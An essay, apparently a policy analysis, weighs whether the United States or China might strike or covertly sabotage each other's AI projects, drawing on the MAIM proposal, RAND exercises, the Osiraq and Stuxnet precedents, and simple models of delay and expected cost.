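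Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Washington in September 2026. Shortly before the meeting, Campbell judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw room for cooperation on its most dangerous risks (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026). The two leaders reached modest agreements to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and to have a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared danger but expected competition to continue.

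The White House also said the leaders would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This makes it harder to assume that officials will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But both leaders seem to be using the word as a new name for AI in general, so it is weak evidence about whether either expects a decisive strategic advantage.

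So far, the two governments have behaved like competitors who see AI as very important, not like enemies who think it will decide which of them survives. This helps explain why neither has bombed the other's data centers, but it is weak evidence about what they would do if they came to see AI that way.

RAND has studied how such a change might affect American decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the president during an imaginary crisis. They first learned that China was starting a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for support.

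The participants disagreed mainly because they had different ideas of what being first would mean. Those who thought AGI would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Participants' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those most worried about AI safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

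These exercises support the view that beliefs about AGI drive decisions, including how much danger to accept. They do not establish how likely a strike is, because advisers in an exercise do not live with the consequences, and many of their proposals were peaceful, such as relaxing energy rules or giving companies access to classified data. The participants also wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether a lead in AGI would last. A government without that ability might have to make its most dangerous decision based on a company's claims about its own product.

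Foreign governments may take such claims seriously too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Boasts that American executives make to attract investors could therefore lead Beijing to think more is at stake, even if nobody in Washington believes them.

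### Whether assurances of restraint could lower the fear

Leaders would fear a rival's AGI less if they believed the rival would not use it to destroy their country's independence. Patell and Guest call such an attack on another country's survival "trampling," and ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not trample them even if AI made it easy. Fearon's commitment problem makes such assurances hard to believe.

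Patell and Guest show the difficulty with a formal model. One country is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its rival cannot tell whether it is restrained or aggressive. The first country can promise restraint and accept a penalty for breaking the promise. The rival can then attack at once or trust the promise. In the basic version of the model, the promise keeps the peace only if the penalty is at least as large as what an aggressive country would gain from domination. If domination is worth 50 and the loss of reputation from breaking the promise is 5, an aggressive country will promise restraint, then break the promise once it is strong enough.

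Spending money simply to show good intentions does not solve this problem. An aggressive country would spend it too, because it has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war. Penalties that look severe today might also seem trivial to a country that AGI had made many times richer. Even a sincere promise may not last, since new leaders take over and great power may change those who hold it.

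The more ambitious proposals try to make the penalty for breaking a promise large or the attack impossible. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. But an aggressive country might retake the chips by force or build other weapons in secret, and Patell and Guest acknowledge that these proposals are far outside normal security policy.

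Patell and Guest have more modest suggestions for the near future. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI systems should behave. Congress could demand earlier notice of covert operations and a larger role in decisions to use force. The Defense Department could tell congressional committees more about weapons developed with AI. Patell and Guest think that each measure would probably be too weak alone, but that several together might reassure a rival. But verification would be hard because the United States would have to show that it had no secret AI system without these limits.

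Assurances can work better when the rival has doubts about the whole danger. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that AGI could end nuclear deterrence, a 70 percent chance that the United States would get such an AGI first if it is possible, and a 50 percent chance that it would then trample China. The chance of total defeat is

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.175

That is slightly above the 15.7 percent that would justify a strike in the example. If American assurances lowered the last figure from 50 to 40 percent, the total would fall to 14 percent and China should hold back. The assurances would not have to be very convincing, because the other doubts already lower the total considerably. But a few threatening speeches could raise the last figure again and undo the effect.

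Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is less comfortable with uncertainty. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows how far ahead anyone is, because governments may then badly misjudge each other. She would prefer a faster and more open race that gave both sides a clearer picture of each other's progress. This would calm a government that had overestimated its rival, but it could alarm one that had underestimated it.

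Patell and Guest regard private diplomatic assurances as weak evidence of intent, since a country that planned to dominate its rivals would give them too. But they think regular meetings can help, because officials who talk often can learn whether the other side believes their assurances and whether it is considering an attack. The Super Intelligence Dialogue could serve that purpose if it continues.

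## Whether attacking an AI project would cost less, and achieve less, than bombing a reactor

When Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor in 1981, it destroyed the one building that mattered and lost no aircraft. Leaders who feared a rival's AI project would probably have no comparable option. Openly bombing a rival's data centers would be far more dangerous and might only delay the project. Secret sabotage would be much less risky, but we can learn little from the record of open strikes about whether great powers would try it.

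### The ladder of attacks in MAIM

In their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder for acting against a rival's AI project. A state starts with espionage to learn how far the rival has come. It can then sabotage the project covertly, for example by degrading a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Open cyberattacks come next, followed by physical attacks on data centers and their power supply, and finally by threats to targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down before a physical attack.

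The proposal depends on AI projects being easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the best models need billions of dollars of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on better models.

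Under mutual assured destruction, a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to destroy the attacker afterward. MAIM requires no punishment, because a state that expects its AI project to fail has less reason to start it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American attacks on Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and even against Iran, the United States does not know how much it destroyed.

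Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats several objections that he raised in 2025 with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat of a physical attack isn't credible. They also argued that each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might start a war over a misunderstanding.

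Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubted that the threat would stop anyone who believed it. A country that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful. The rival would have to spend money on protection, might choose less alarming methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. This is a reasonable defense of a more modest MAIM, in which sabotage slows and steers a rival without stopping it.

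### How an AI project differs from Osiraq

| | Osiraq, 1981 | A leading American or Chinese AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | One reactor | Dozens of data centers and chip factories, or more |
| Finding them | A known site that inspectors visited | Large data centers are easy to see, but not what they are computing |
| Copies | None | A trained model is a set of files |
| Rebuilding | Iraq never rebuilt the reactor | New chips and data centers arrive all the time |
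| What survives an attack | Scientists and their knowledge | Researchers, methods and copies of models |
| Sign that time is running out | The reactor was about to start | No agreed sign |

The number of targets depends partly on how much an attacker hopes to achieve. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an essay that quantitatively models strikes on computing power, estimates several dozen targets, fewer than Mazarr's figure of hundreds. Striking several dozen would still be a much larger operation than the American attack on Iran in June 2025, which hit three sites.

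Computing power is concentrated enough to make some sites very tempting targets. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers had only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. But the United States has other very large sites, and China is much less able to use conventional force across an ocean. According to the essay on strikes, a Chinese attack is almost infeasible.

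Even if an attacker destroyed the right building, the model might survive, because developers save copies during training and can continue elsewhere from the last good version. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that companies may learn to spread training over several locations or move it into protected underground facilities. Researchers would also still know their methods, just as Iraq still had its scientists after the raid on Osiraq.

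Some AI models are beyond the reach of any strike because their developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and people can keep copies anywhere. The best of these models is Chinese. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

Wildeford and Delaney also argue that a country only three months behind has less to fear, and that China could probably steal an American model if it fell further behind. Theft would reduce the gap with much less risk than a missile strike. But a stolen model is less useful to a country with fewer chips to run it on, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a small lead could grow very quickly once AI systems did all the work of building better ones.

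### How long a strike would delay a rival

The essay on strikes estimates a delay of roughly one to five years. Its model begins with forecasts of how much computing power each country will have and how quickly AI will speed up its own development. It then removes some of one country's computing power and calculates how much later that country reaches a given level of AI.

Destroying existing chips achieves little, because countries are adding new ones so fast. Suppose a country's stock of chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90 percent of it. The chips it plans to add in the next year equal its whole stock before the attack, so after one year it has 1.1 times its original stock, compared with 2 times without the attack. After two years it has 3.1 times instead of 4, and is less than five months behind schedule.

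An attacker could prevent this recovery by destroying the few factories that make advanced chips. In the model, such a strike causes a much longer delay, but only if it happens before the defender has installed most of the chips it needs. Leaders would therefore gain most from attacking early, when they had the least evidence that the rival's AI was dangerous. The attacker could also keep bombing new data centers as they opened, but that would mean fighting a long war against a nuclear power.

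The defender can also concentrate its surviving chips in its leading company. If that company had a quarter of the country's chips before an attack, and the government gave it nine-tenths of the surviving chips afterward, the attack would have to destroy more than 72 percent of the country's chips to leave the company worse off. A weaker attack, such as a blockade of Taiwan, might even help the leading company, an outcome the essay calls "involuntary industrial policy."

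In the model's scenarios, no attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. This result depends on a forecast that AI will greatly accelerate AI research. If AI did not, better software would make up for less of the lost hardware, and the delay could be longer. The model covers only attacks on computing power and the factories that supply it.

A delay of one to five years is not obviously shorter than the delays states have expected from bombing nuclear plants. Robert Johnson thought that destroying China's plants in 1964 would delay its program by four or five years, and American officials claimed that the 2025 strikes on Iran set its program back about two years. So it is only partly right that an attack on AI would achieve less than an attack on a nuclear program. It would fall far short of stopping the project for good, but so did most attacks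 on nuclear programs.

How much the delay is worth depends on why the attacker fears the rival's AI. If the AI would cause a loss every year, a three-year delay avoids only about 14 percent of the total, by the same calculation as for China's bomb in 1964. But if the attacker fears that the rival will get AGI first, a delay could avoid nearly all of the loss by letting the attacker overtake the rival. When the countries are only months apart, a one-year delay might be enough.

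The attacker would overtake its rival only if its own AI industry survived the response. Mueller thinks a country losing the race might welcome an exchange of attacks. But according to the essay on strikes, China would end up even further behind, because it depends heavily on imported and smuggled Nvidia chips and would damage its own supply by attacking America's. The essay's argument seems more convincing for a long competition, in which the speed of rebuilding matters more than the number of chips lost on the first day, though a desperate government might care only about the next few months.

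Russia is in a different position, because it has little AI industry to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI program might prefer outright preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models. But Russia could hardly use a few years' delay to catch up, so it would risk a great deal to postpone the outcome it feared.

### Whether anyone would know when to strike

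Israel could plan its raid on Osiraq around the date the reactor would start running. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest a comparable red line for AI, which they call an "intelligence recursion." It begins when large numbers of AI systems do AI research without people. Hendrycks thinks this stage would probably last months, and that rivals could notice it and interfere.

David Abecassis disagrees in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to advanced AI development. A recursion might happen too fast for a foreign government to notice and respond, or so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. AI companies already use AI for part of their research, and each new model does somewhat more of the work.

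Abecassis also thinks it would be hard to ban the dangerous abilities while allowing useful ones. Training a model to be better at programming will probably make it better at AI research too. Even the developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it considerably after the main training. Foreign spies would have to judge all this from a distance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is harder than MAIM's authors acknowledge.

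Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without a precise red line. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no one has taken the grid down. This is a good answer to the claim that ambiguous threats never work, but it creates a problem for MAIM, because if fear of retaliation stops China from attacking the power grid, it may also stop China from crippling the American AI industry.

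Poor information could lead to an attack as well as prevent one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the example of a government that wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced model in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. If the government fired missiles at that data center, it would risk nuclear war without damaging the project.

Governments might also hesitate to fire missiles at a data center over AI training, which is a normal activity. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM would require people to see a large training run as something like an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the danger, and some people in Washington have begun to discuss the idea openly. In 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security, urged the government to study what it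 could do if China were about to reach AGI first, including military strikes on Chinese data centers. He wanted agencies to work out which facilities they would hit, what intelligence would justify a strike, and how likely a general war would be. Stokes was calling for planning, though, and governments plan many attacks they never carry out.

Oscar Delaney later returned to the subject with a more favorable view of MAIM. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims about an American lead in superintelligence and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true:

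| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the probability that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. But Delaney defines the second claim to include a six-month delay, so the first two claims alone imply a 42 percent chance of one. The 25 percent is the chance that the United States also gives in.

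Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions runs from cyberattacks and sabotage by hired criminals, through assassinations of researchers and missile strikes, to nuclear detonations, so neither number is the chance of an open strike. He thinks China would be much less likely to choose the more severe actions. Someone could therefore accept all of his probabilities and still think a missile strike on a data center was very unlikely.

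### Sabotage without open war

The best-known precedent for sabotaging an AI project is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it. The worm changed the centrifuges' speed until some of them broke, while operators saw normal readings.

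Stuxnet was a remarkable technical achievement, but its effect was modest. Abecassis notes that it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium, and the United States and Israel later bombed the same plant. But the sabotage drew little retaliation. Iran fired no missiles in response, although American prosecutors later charged several Iranians with a series of cyberattacks on American banks.

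Iran had no nuclear weapons, so Stuxnet alone cannot show that countries would take such risks with a nuclear power. North Korea is a closer case. The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on its missile program in 2014, eight years after its first nuclear test. Many of its missiles failed in those years, though experts disagreed about whether sabotage was the reason. By the end of 2017, North Korea had tested a missile with enough range to reach the United States.

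The United States also sabotaged Soviet technology during the Cold War. In 1981 France gave the United States documents from a Soviet intelligence officer that showed which Western technologies Soviet spies were trying to obtain. Gus Weiss, a White House official who helped plan the American response, later wrote that the CIA arranged for the Soviets to get faulty versions, and that defective computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment. A more famous claim, that sabotaged software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline, is disputed. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons at the time, but its ability to retaliate did not stop the United States from secretly interfering with its technology, including some used by its military.

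This operation was much less provocative than wrecking a data center, because Soviet spies had stolen the faulty goods and their government could hardly protest. But it shows that the absence of open strikes on great powers is a poor guide to what they do to each other in secret.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that past sabotage has typically happened during wars, and treats the historical record as an open research question. The peacetime record is especially hard to study because of a selection effect. The bombing of a reactor becomes public, but if a spy ruins a training run, the developers may blame a software error and historians may never hear about it.

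AI projects also have defenses that Natanz lacked. Developers constantly measure how well a model is learning, so they would probably notice interference, and they could then restart from an earlier copy. Their hardware is varied and spread among different companies, which makes it harder for a single cyberweapon to damage most of it. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both countries, but Abecassis had not yet seen sabotage, or even missile strikes, stop AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

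Sabotage also becomes harder to repeat, because a victim that discovers how someone got into its systems can close the gap, disconnect its most important computers from outside networks and screen its employees more carefully. A country that wanted to delay a rival for years would need many different methods rather than a single operation like Stuxnet.

A large cyberattack might also provoke severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A worm that ruined a few training runs would be very unlikely to provoke one, but the risk would be much greater if an attack shut down half the country's data centers, along with the hospitals and banks that used them.

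### How the decision changes with the method

This table applies the simple rule for when to strike to different kinds of attack, again assuming a direct cost of 1 and a loss of 100 from nuclear war.

| Attack | Stakes | Chance of success | Chance of nuclear retaliation | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open strike on a few vital sites | 50 | 70% | 10% | 35 | 11 | Strike |
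| Open strike on a dispersed project | 50 | 20% | 10% | 10 | 11 | Refrain |
| Covert sabotage | 10 | 30% | 1% | 3 | 2 | Go ahead |
| Covert sabotage of a well-protected project | 10 | 10% | 1% | 1 | 2 | Refrain |
| The same, with higher stakes | 50 | 10% | 1% | 5 | 2 | Go ahead |

The leaders in the first two rows are equally frightened, but they attack if the project has a few vital sites and hold back if it is spread out. High stakes alone therefore don't determine whether a strike is likely. At these stakes, an open strike is worthwhile only with at least a 22 percent chance of success.

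Covert sabotage can make sense even when the stakes are only a fifth as high, because it carries little risk of nuclear war. A government could therefore try it without believing that AGI will decide its country's fate. People who expect great powers to leave each other's AI projects entirely alone are using a record of open strikes to predict whether states will attempt sabotage, which is much less risky.

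But an attack may only delay the rival. If the open strike in the first row caused a three-year delay, and so avoided only 14 percent of the loss, its expected benefit would fall from 35 to about 5 and leaders should hold back. The sabotage in the third row would have to avoid at least two-thirds of the loss to be worthwhile, and a few ruined training runs are unlikely to do that. If the stakes were 50 and the chance of success were still 30 percent, the sabotage would have to avoid only 13 percent of the loss.

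Both conclusions change if a short delay lets the attacker take the lead. A state might then be more tempted to use an intelligence service that could reliably set a rival back six months than a bomber force that could set it back three years.

### Attacks on data centers and the case for resilience

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This was not a preventive strike on an AI project, since Iran was already at war with the United States, and the data centers were in third countries and provided ordinary computing services to businesses. Still, the attack shows that a government under bombardment may treat an American company's data centers as part of its enemy's strength. If the United States and China went to war over Taiwan, each might attack the other's data centers for similar reasons. Delaney thinks such attacks would seem much less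 outlandish once fighting had begun.

Mazarr would rather make AI projects hard to attack than rely on threats to attack them. Under his alternative to MAIM, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would also watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind, and hide, disperse, harden and duplicate its facilities. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If so, no country would face a single moment when it had to strike or submit. This is less reassuring if Rendall and his co-authors are right that an early stage of the intelligence explosion is arguably already under way.

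The Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published through RAND in April 2026, also relies on resilience and is inspired by developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Its second part is to quickly find ways to counter the new weapons that rivals develop with AI. If the United States could do that, a Chinese lead in AI would be less frightening and American leaders would have less reason to attack. The strategy is not meant to win the AI race or slow it down.

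*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review, praises the plan's emphasis on resilience but doubts that the plan would work. Protecting data centers could be expensive and slow American companies, and Beijing might see this as preparation for a bid for dominance. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the United States might have no time to find ways to counter new weapons. The last objection is the most serious, though it applies to almost any plan that does not stop the race.

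Supporters of MAIM worry instead that AI projects will be too well protected. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want the highest level of cybersecurity. The security would still have to keep terrorists from stealing a model while letting a foreign government sabotage it, which would be difficult for any company to achieve.

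Protecting a project only against hackers is dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to stop them. If better cybersecurity cut the chance of successful sabotage to 3 percent, then even with stakes of 50, sabotage would bring an expected benefit of 1.5 at a cost of 2, so a rival would give it up. But if the project still depended on a few large buildings, an open strike would remain as attractive as in the first row of the table. Spreading the work over many sites, with spare chips and copies of the models, would make missiles less useful too.
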